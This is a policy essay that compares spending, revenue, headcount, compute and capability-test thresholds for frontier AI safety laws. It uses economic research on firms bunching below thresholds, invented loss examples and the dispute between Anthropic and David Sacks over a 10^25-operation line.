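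They compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates drugs mostly one product at a time, since a drug already on sale rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does later. A bank's failings can suddenly make a safe financial product dangerous, so regulators supervise the whole bank. A widely used AI system similarly needs continuous attention, because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it.

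Supervising the company also removes the need to define what counts as a new model. Under a model-based law, a developer that changes its system every week must work out which changes require a new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require regular reports on any major new capabilities the developer has found, and a report whenever it makes a decision likely to substantially increase capability or risk.

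#### Objections

One objection is that a developer could divide its research among several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one. Bank regulators, for example, use tests of common control. They also think that the five to ten American companies at the frontier could hardly split up unnoticed.

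They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities could spread to many developers behind the frontier. In that case, they argue, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but not enough. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and admit that they have no very good answer for regulating everyone else.

DeepSeek shows how soon this could matter. Even the higher estimate of its V3 model's cost, about $56 million, is far below $1 billion. But SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Whether DeepSeek ever passed $1 billion in a year would depend on when it bought the servers and how much of their cost a regulator attributed to AI research rather than to the affiliated hedge fund's trading.

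The sample trigger might also have missed OpenAI in 2022. The company lost about $540 million that year, according to The Information, so its total spending was probably around $570 million. The clause on planned spending could have covered OpenAI in early 2023, but outsiders can't easily check a company's plans.

#### The spending test in Congress

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act sets its spending threshold for a large developer at $1 billion over 36 months, or about $333 million a year, a third of what Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. The U.S. House of Representatives text counts amounts "paid or incurred" whether the developer expenses them immediately or writes them off over several years, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by choosing one accounting treatment over the other.

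The text also counts spending on security and evaluation, which slightly penalises caution, as does counting the computation used for refusal training. A developer that spends $950 million on training would pass the $1 billion threshold by spending another $60 million on safety tests.

The table applies four financial tests to hypothetical developers. Each has trained one model with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of about $139 million.

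| Developer | State laws today | New York's original test | FRONTIER Act, "large" | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New laboratory with no revenue that spent $1.2bn on development last year | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open-weight laboratory with $40m revenue and $400m development spending in each of the past three years | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Software company with $600m revenue last year and $300m of development spending, all last year | Yes | Yes | No | No |
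| Retailer with $50bn revenue and $200m of development spending, all last year | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The federal test does not cover the new laboratory because its revenue is below $50 million, regardless of how much it spends. New York's original test covers all four because the training run alone costs more than $100 million.

### What firms do at money thresholds

The clearest evidence on corporate disclosure rules comes from American listed companies. Many of these rules apply once a company's public float, the market value of shares held by outsiders, passes a fixed amount. For example, an outside auditor generally had to certify the financial controls of companies with a float above $75 million.

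In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2024), Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu looked for companies bunching at float limits that took effect between 1992 and 2012. They found significant bunching below several limits, and used it to estimate that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median listed company 4.1 percent of its market value, or about $16 million for a company worth $400 million.

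The costs deterred new listings more than they drove listed companies to leave the market, but they explained only a small part of the decline in the number of listed companies. Like other bunching estimates, these depend on the counterfactual distribution.

A 2009 study by Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman examined how companies kept their public float, the value of shares held by outsiders, below $75 million. Companies with a reason to stay small invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares that outsiders held, disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings. Some of these changes cost the business very little. For example, if outsiders hold 10 million shares worth $10 each and a director buys 3 million of them, the float falls from $100 million to $70 million while staff and sales stay the same.

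British value-added tax is an example of how smaller businesses respond to a revenue threshold. Firms must register for the tax once their sales over twelve months pass a limit, which rose from £58,000 in 2004 to £81,000 in 2014. Li Liu, Ben Lockwood, Miguel Almunia and Eddy Tam used tax records from those years and found that firms bunched just below the limit, though almost half of the firms below it had registered voluntarily. Firms that sold mainly to other businesses were more likely to register voluntarily, because their customers could reclaim the tax, while those that sold to consumers were more likely to bunch.

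AI developers could divide in a similar way. A small laboratory that sells to banks may publish a safety framework because its customers ask for one. A laboratory that gives away its model weights has no such customers, so it has more reason to stay below the threshold.

Companies can bunch below a revenue or spending threshold even if the only change above it is closer supervision. In Spain, a special tax unit monitors companies with operating revenue above €6 million. Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez found that companies bunched below that amount to avoid the unit. They found a stronger response in industries whose transactions leave more of a paper trail, and took this as a sign that inspectors can do more with good records.

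### Which figures are easiest to move

Public float is much easier to adjust than headcount, because it depends on the share price and on who owns the shares, and is usually measured on a single day of the year. A small shop can also hide cash sales more easily than it can hide an employee. A company with $500 million in revenue would find it harder to falsify that figure, since auditors examine the accounts and customers keep their own records. Developers also want investors to see high revenue, which discourages them from understating it.

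Developers are more likely to use the legal methods. A developer on course for $505 million in revenue could deliver a $6 million contract in January instead of December and keep the lighter duties for another year, even if it earned $1 billion in that year. California's act also does not say whether revenue includes the share kept by a reseller. If customers pay $600 million through a cloud company that keeps a fifth, the developer could argue that its revenue was only $480 million.

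The FRONTIER Act would give developers less room to delay their duties by timing contracts. It would total the previous 36 months on the first day of every month, so moving a contract by a few weeks would delay the duties by only about that long. After the law's first year, a developer that crossed the threshold would have 90 days to publish its safety framework.

Few developers would hold back real sales to stay under $500 million. In the French model with an exponent of 0.5, a developer whose ideal revenue is *R* million dollars and which stops at 500 loses

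(*R* − 500)² / 2*R*

million dollars a year. If the duties cost $2 million, stopping pays only for developers whose ideal revenue is below about $547 million. A developer whose revenue doubles every year would pass through that range in less than two months. The motive would be stronger for a private company in New York that wanted to keep its owners' names from the regulator, because large developers must disclose everyone who holds at least 5 percent.

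Research spending is easier to adjust than revenue because someone must decide what counts as research. A company that runs its products and trains its models in the same data centre has to divide the cost between them, and a threshold on research spending would encourage it to assign more of that cost to the products. Auditors check that a company's total spending is right, but have less reason to question how it is divided.

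Spending thresholds have an advantage over headcount thresholds. A developer that replaces employees with contractors, a data-labelling company or AI agents lowers its headcount, but its payments for development work still count toward a spending threshold. Appenzeller expects large companies to avoid cost thresholds by having a partner abroad train a model, then building on it once the partner releases the weights. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, money paid to the partner for that training would still count, but a regulator would have to find the payment.

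## Comparing and combining thresholds

Any threshold exempts some developers, whether it is set in staff, computing operations, test scores or dollars. Exempting a developer is a mistake only if the duties would have prevented more harm than they cost. Other developers may shrink to get below the threshold, and the harm they cause afterwards also matters. Economists studied this trade-off long before anyone proposed AI safety laws.

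### When an exemption pays

*Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) models an industry whose output harms other people, such as a polluting one. Firms have different production costs, and the government can observe a firm's output but not its costs. Each unit does harm *h*ₙ if the firm is unregulated and a smaller harm *h*ᵣ if it complies with the rules. Complying costs a fixed sum plus an amount per unit. Only firms that produce more than *q*ₑ units have to comply.

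In this model, the most efficient firms produce well above the limit and comply, and the least efficient would have stayed below it anyway. Firms in between cut production to exactly *q*ₑ, because they lose less in sales than compliance would cost them. They correspond to the French firms with 49 employees.

Economists usually count that shrinking as damage. Kaplow shows that it can be a benefit, because the output the firm gives up was harmful too. Consider a firm that is only just willing to shrink. The compliance cost it saves must equal the profit it gives up, or it would not be undecided. For society as a whole, the only thing left to compare is the harm:

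gain from letting the firm shrink = *h*ᵣ × *q*ᵣ − *h*ₙ × *q*ₑ

Here *q*ᵣ is the number of units the firm would produce if it complied. Suppose that is 100, the firm can avoid the rules by shrinking to the limit of 50, and each unregulated unit does 5 of harm. If compliance cuts the harm to 3 a unit, the firm does 300 of harm at full size and 250 after shrinking, so society gains 50 when it shrinks. If compliance cuts the harm to 1 a unit, the firm does 100 at full size and 250 after shrinking, so society loses 150. Letting firms escape the rules is therefore worse when compliance reduces harm more.

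The compliance cost cancels out of that comparison, so Kaplow reaches the surprising result that higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a larger exemption. They change which firm is on the margin, which can raise or lower the best limit. If unregulated output is harmful enough, the best policy is no exemption, however high the compliance cost, because an exemption would keep small firms in business that do more harm than good.

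An exemption is worthwhile when small firms produce more value than harm even without regulation, and when the rules leave substantial harm at firms that comply. In the model, rules with a suitable exemption are always better than no rules. A government could set the exemption limit just below the largest firm's output. That firm would cut production slightly to qualify, at almost no cost to itself, and harm would fall even though no firm complied with the rules.

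These benefits depend on harm falling along with the quantity the rule measures, which is roughly true of training compute but not of headcount.

An exemption can also draw harmful work towards exempt firms. Kaplow cites evidence that American air quality suffered when production shifted to new small plants that inspectors rarely visited. A large AI company could similarly leave its riskiest fine-tuning to a small partner.

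Kaplow also describes an alternative to a mandatory limit, in which the government charges every firm for the harm it does. In the example, the charge is 5 a unit for an unregulated firm and 1 a unit for one that complies. A firm making 100 units would save 400 in charges by complying, so it would choose to comply whenever that cost less than 400. For AI, the government would have to put a price on the expected harm from each model, and nobody can do that with any accuracy.

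An older model, in Brock and Evans's *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985), is more favorable to tiered rules, which impose lighter requirements on smaller firms. They find that when compliance costs larger firms less per unit, tiers can sometimes make some people better off and nobody worse off. But Kaplow points out that the government in their model can see each firm's type, which AI regulators can't. Douglas and Land Pejoska, in *Regulation and small business*, reach a similar conclusion but warn that tiers discourage small firms from growing.

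### Five invented firms

A duty is worth imposing on a developer when the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost. The five invented firms below show how different thresholds perform on that test. Complying costs each firm 5 units of money a year.

| Firm | Staff | Training compute | Harm the duties would prevent | Net gain from covering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a large laboratory | Thousands | 3 × 10²⁶ | 100 | 95 |
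| B, a smaller laboratory | 200 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 40 | 35 |
| C, a team fine-tuning an open model | 30 | Far below 10²⁵ | 10 | 5 |
| D, a software firm with a weak model | 2,000 | Below 10²⁵ | 1 | −4 |
| E, an efficient large laboratory | Thousands | 6 × 10²⁵ | 90 | 85 |

A perfect rule would cover A, B, C and E but not D, for a total gain of 220. The loss from any other rule is 220 minus its total gain.

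A threshold of 250 employees exempts B and C, which loses 35 and 5, and covers D, which wastes 4, for a total loss of 44. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers only A and loses 125, mostly because it misses E. A threshold of 10²⁵ misses only C and loses 5. Capability tests pick out the right four firms, but testing all five loses 2 each, or 10 in total.

On these numbers, the 10²⁵-operation threshold performs best. If better training methods let B and E build the same models with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, those models would fall below the threshold.

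| Rule | Loss at first | Loss after the efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|
| 250 employees | 44 | 44 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 125 | 125 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 5 | 125 |
| Capability tests | 10 | 10 |

The change could come quickly. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, B's model will need fewer than 10²⁵ operations after about five months and E's after a year. If it improves threefold a year, this will take about eight months for B and 20 months for E. While B is below the threshold and E is still above it, the loss is 40, about the same as under the headcount limit.

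### What decides the ranking

The loss from the 10²⁵ threshold stays low if B and E use better methods to train stronger models with the same compute, as developers often do. The threshold fails only if B and E use those methods to make their training runs smaller, or if new laboratories reach the same abilities with less compute.

The 10²⁵ line also looks good because the example makes C only mildly dangerous. If C were fine-tuning its model to break into computers, and duties on it would prevent 100 units of harm instead of 10, the loss would be 95 under the 10²⁵ line and 134 under the headcount limit. The loss from testing would still be 10.

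Testing does well because the example assumes that tests are always right. If tests missed each dangerous firm with probability *q*, the expected loss would be 10 + 220*q*, which is higher than under the headcount limit once *q* passes about 15 percent. A developer that tests its own models half-heartedly could easily have an error rate that high.

The losses also depend on the number of harmless firms. With a hundred more firms like D, the loss would be 444 under the headcount limit and 210 if every firm were tested, but still 5 under the 10²⁵ line. The compute line is much better than the other two rules at leaving out ordinary software companies, of which there are a great many.

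If E replaced staff with AI agents and had only 240 employees, it would be exempt, and the loss under the headcount limit would rise from 44 to 129.

Assuming a uniform compliance cost of 5 hardly affects the ranking, because most of the gains and losses come from B and E, where the harm is many times the cost. The assumption does matter for C, because if compliance cost a 30-person team 12, exempting that team would be the right choice. Few good estimates of compliance costs exist, so nobody can say whether exempting real firms like C would be right.

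### The triggers side by side

| | Headcount | Training compute | Capability tests | Revenue | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to hazard | Weak, since ten people can modify a strong model | Moderate, and weakening | Closest, if the tests are good | Weak, and misses open weights | Moderate, since it tracks effort |
| Ease of checking | Easy with payroll filings | Hard without the developer's records | Hardest, since it needs testers and access | Easy with audited accounts | Total is easy, the research share is not |
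| When a developer knows | At any time | Before training | After training | At the end of the year | During the year |
| Drift if the value stays fixed | Exempts stronger models each year | Exempts stronger models and covers more ordinary ones | Covers more models each year | Slow, through inflation and growth | Cheaper chips let more developers out |
| Main ways to game it | Contractors, AI agents | Distillation, uncounted computation, inference | Weak testing | Delayed contracts | Relabelling research as operations |
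| Burden on small firms | None below the limit | None unless they train large models | High if everyone must test | None until sales grow | None until budgets grow |

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) compare the same options in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. They advise legislators to choose a threshold based on the purpose of the duty. Headcount or revenue makes sense for protecting start-ups, test results for preventing misuse, and the number of users for addressing disruption across society.

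The California Report on Frontier AI Policy compares thresholds by when a developer can know the value, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. For example, a duty to control training data can't begin with a test result that arrives after training ends. The report also warns about rules that let companies decide whether they are covered, citing an earlier New York AI rule that may have failed because so many companies did nothing. Compute thresholds have the same weakness, since developers calculate their own totals. Three months after the report, Newsom signed SB 53, whose yearly review uses nearly the same three considerations.

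Bommasani and colleagues advise against using general company measures such as headcount. They note that DeepSeek built an influential model with a small team, and that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI can look small by conventional measures. A huge company in another industry, however, could be covered merely for trying out AI. Bommasani and colleagues would not rely on compute alone either. They see promise in risk tests and user counts, but few tests are trustworthy enough yet, and the developer of an open-weight model often doesn't know how many people use it.

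### Requiring two tests, or either of two

An "and" test, like the one the state laws use for their heavier duties, covers only developers that meet every threshold. Adding a threshold can only shrink the set of covered developers, and a developer can escape the duties by getting under any one threshold. An "or" test covers developers that meet at least one threshold, so a developer must get under all of them to escape.

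The five firms show the difference.

| Rule | Loss at first | Loss after the efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations and 250 employees | 40 | 125 |
| 10²⁵ operations alone | 5 | 125 |
| 10²⁵ operations or 250 employees | 9 | 44 |

The "or" test has a slightly higher loss than the compute line at first, because it covers D unnecessarily. After the efficiency gains, it still covers E because of E's headcount, so its loss is 81 lower than the compute line's. The extra initial loss is worth accepting when the combined thresholds fail for different reasons, as headcount and compute do. Revenue and research spending often fail together, since both are low at a young company.

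However, if there were a hundred more firms like D, an "or" test with headcount would lose 409 at first. A company measure is therefore better as a second condition on firms that have trained a large model than as a condition that is enough by itself to cover a firm.

### Using compute to decide whom to test

Bommasani and colleagues agree with Heim and Koessler that compute works best as a first filter. A developer above the threshold would have to test its model, and the results would determine its duties.

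Suppose the five invented firms share the market with fifty others that have weak models, each with 1 unit of preventable harm. Ten of the fifty wasted more than 10²⁵ operations on their models, and the other forty used fewer. A threshold at 10²⁵ that imposes duties directly now loses 45, because it covers the ten unnecessarily and misses C. Testing all 55 firms loses 110. Testing only the 13 firms above the threshold costs 26 and still misses C, for a total loss of 31.

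A test costs 2 and saves 4 each time it releases a harmless firm, so testing is worthwhile only if more than half of the firms above the line are harmless. In the original example none of them were, so testing A, B and E would have wasted 6. A high line therefore has little need for tests. A low line needs them, but it can be set much lower than a line that imposes duties outright, and it would still catch B and E after their training runs shrink.

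Under the EU's threshold, a developer whose model exceeds it must argue that the obligations should not apply. Bommasani and colleagues note that a scientific panel can alert the European Commission to a risky model that falls below the numerical thresholds, and that such a model can also be designated based on its reach, such as having at least 10,000 registered business users.

None of these filters catches C, which uses very little compute and may have few users. A legislature could regulate C through the company whose model C modified, or leave it to general criminal and liability law. Testing every team that fine-tunes an open model would be impractical.

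### Phasing in the duties

Every rule discussed so far has been all or nothing. Phasing in duties makes misclassifying a firm less serious, because a firm just below a threshold still has some duties.

Suppose a light version of the duties, such as publishing test results and reporting incidents, costs 1 and prevents half the harm. The 250-employee limit now imposes the full duties on A, D and E and the light ones on B and C. B gains 19 instead of 35, and C gains 4 instead of 5. Including the 4 wasted on D, the total loss is 21 instead of 44. The light tier cuts the loss from a bad trigger by about half, which is a strong argument for tiers when nobody is sure which trigger to use.

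Phasing also weakens the motive for avoidance. A duty that costs $2 million a year gives a developer a financial reason to stop at 10²⁶ operations if its ideal run is up to about 17 percent larger. If a law split that cost into four duties of $0.5 million, each with its own threshold, only developers whose ideal runs were up to about 9 percent above a threshold would have a financial reason to stop there. Assuming runs are spread evenly, about twice as many developers would stop at some threshold, but none would give up more than $0.5 million to do so, and the total value lost would fall by about half.

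The FRONTIER Act goes furthest in phasing duties by money. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* sets out its three levels of duties, while the state laws have two. The levels in all these laws begin at 10²⁶ operations, so a developer below that threshold has no duties under them. Phasing by money eases the burden on small companies above the threshold but does not address a dangerous model below it.

With more levels, companies have more work to do to determine which one they are in, and regulators have more boundaries to check. Four separate thresholds might well cost more in legal advice than they save, so it probably makes sense to have no more than two or three levels, with light duties starting well below the frontier.

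### Keeping the values current

California's yearly review of SB 53 can only produce recommendations. If the Department of Technology recommended a new threshold in January 2027 and the legislature passed it that autumn, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, developers would by then need about a sixth as much compute for the same capability, so the new threshold would already be out of date unless the legislature had allowed for those gains when setting it.

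The European Commission can change its threshold, or add benchmarks and indicators, much faster than a statute can be passed. It does this through a delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law under a power granted by that law. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three.

Bommasani and colleagues say a law should allow the metric to be replaced, as well as the number. California's review could recommend replacing the metric, since it covers the definitions.

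A law could also put the schedule in its text. If it divided a 10²⁵ threshold by three each year, the threshold would be about 3.7 × 10²³ after three years, and developers could plan for that. But if efficiency improved sixfold a year, the threshold would be eight times too high by then, and if efficiency stopped improving, it would needlessly cover many ordinary models. An agency could correct the rate, and the schedule would apply whenever the agency did nothing. Developers benefit from agency delay under a fixed threshold, because more capable models fall outside the rules every year. Under a falling threshold, delay gradually brings more developers under the rules, which gives them a reason to press for a decision.

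Lowering the compute threshold would subject many small developers to the obligations unless the law also had a financial condition. Anthropic's proposal combines a lower compute threshold with such a condition.

### The dispute over a 10²⁵ line

Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal legislation in June. It would cover companies that develop models using more than 10²⁵ operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million. The company has since moved closer to the state laws on revenue and much further from them on compute.

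#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI is improving too fast for disclosure to be enough. It says that models could barely write code a few years ago, and that in 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic expects the same abilities that speed up drug discovery to make biological weapons easier to develop. It also worries about losing control of AI systems and about AI doing AI research, which could make the other dangers worse.

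Anthropic wants covered developers to test their models, publish the results and regular risk reports, hire at least one qualified independent evaluator, and protect their model weights from theft. Under its proposal, the government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, with fines tied to worldwide revenue. Anthropic argues that powers this strong should apply only to large companies.

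The financial condition deals with several problems in existing laws. It counts only revenue from AI, so it would exclude a $50 billion retailer with one unprofitable model. The spending alternative would cover the laboratory that spent $1.2 billion before selling anything, which the state laws leave in their lighter tier. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and says a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

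There is now a stronger argument for the compute line than any in the June document. Kaplan's 4 December disclosure made clear that a federal line at 10²⁶ would not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026. Anthropic would be asking Congress to cover its own models, though it would also benefit if its large competitors had the same duties.

#### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected to a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. On 17 October, after Politico published the draft, he asked on X whether 10²⁵ was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond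 Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models take about 10²⁷ operations, so the proposed threshold is a hundred times too low and would apply rules meant for advanced systems to much weaker ones. He argues that the cost would fall hardest on small companies and independent developers, while established laboratories could easily absorb it and would be protected from competition.

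Sacks also objects to the kind of regulation that a threshold would trigger. In August he said that mandatory testing would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and put the United States at a disadvantage to China, which would not adopt the same limits. He added that frontier AI is too powerful to centralise. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September he proposed relying on product liability instead of an approval system. Companies could release models freely but would pay for the harm their products did.

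#### Weighing the two

The hundredfold gap is Sacks's weakest point. He may be right about the largest models, but Anthropic's disclosure came four days after his remarks, and many models at or near the frontier are evidently within a factor of ten of 10²⁵. The comparison also ignores gains in efficiency. Methods have improved threefold to sixfold a year since Grok 3 passed 10²⁶ in February 2025, so a run of 10²⁵ operations today would match one of about 7 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ then. A threshold of 10²⁵ today therefore roughly corresponds to the frontier of less than two years ago, which the state laws treated as dangerous enough to regulate.

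Sacks would have a strong case about small companies if there were no financial condition, because a developer could then be covered after a training run costing about $14 million. The June framework includes the condition, so a start-up that trains a large model has no obligations until it earns $500 million or spends $1 billion on research. At that point, a hypothetical $2 million a year in compliance costs would be 0.4 percent of its revenue or 0.2 percent of its research budget. The fight over the bill should therefore be about keeping the condition.

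His objection is strongest over the long term, because the framework's dollar amounts and number of operations are fixed while the AI industry is growing quickly. As most software comes to include AI, nearly all of a software company's revenue could count as "AI-derived". Companies that adapt other developers' models would also raise the question of whose computation counts. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, might cross Anthropic's threshold only if the law included Moonshot's share of the computation. Rules written for a few laboratories could cover dozens of software companies within a few years. Lawmakers could deal with much of this by limiting AI revenue to sales of access to models, counting only a developer's own computation, and reviewing the thresholds regularly.

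The argument about queues applies to a system in which every model waits for approval. The leaked draft would instead require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Safety advocates attacked the draft for making dangerous models harder to stop. Testing before release could still cause delays, and a three-month delay would be as long as the gap between the best closed models and the best Chinese open-weight one.

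Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) counters the claim that regulation kills competition by noting that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, though they have long had more rules to follow than AI laboratories. The comparison doesn't address competition with China, because restaurants don't lose customers to foreign rivals while waiting for permits. Amodei's answer on China, as Mowshowitz describes it, is that America has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter controls on chips, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

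Amodei also wants to keep liability, but in addition to regulation. The advantage of liability over any threshold is that it applies to any company whose model causes harm, whatever its staff, compute or revenue. But a company can pay only what it has. If a laboratory with $50 million causes a $1 billion disaster, the victims can recover at most a twentieth of their losses, so the laboratory has little reason to prevent the rest. Kaplow notes that this is a standard argument for regulating small firms in advance, though laws often exempt them.

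Neither side has said much about a laboratory like B, with 200 people and a strong model. Anthropic's financial condition would exempt B if it earned and spent little, which would raise the loss in the five-firm example from 5 to 40. Sacks would also exempt B and rely on lawsuits, though the company might have no money to pay. Giving every developer above 10²⁵ light duties, and reserving the expensive ones for companies that pass the financial test, would cut the loss from 40 to 21 and cost B only 1 a year.
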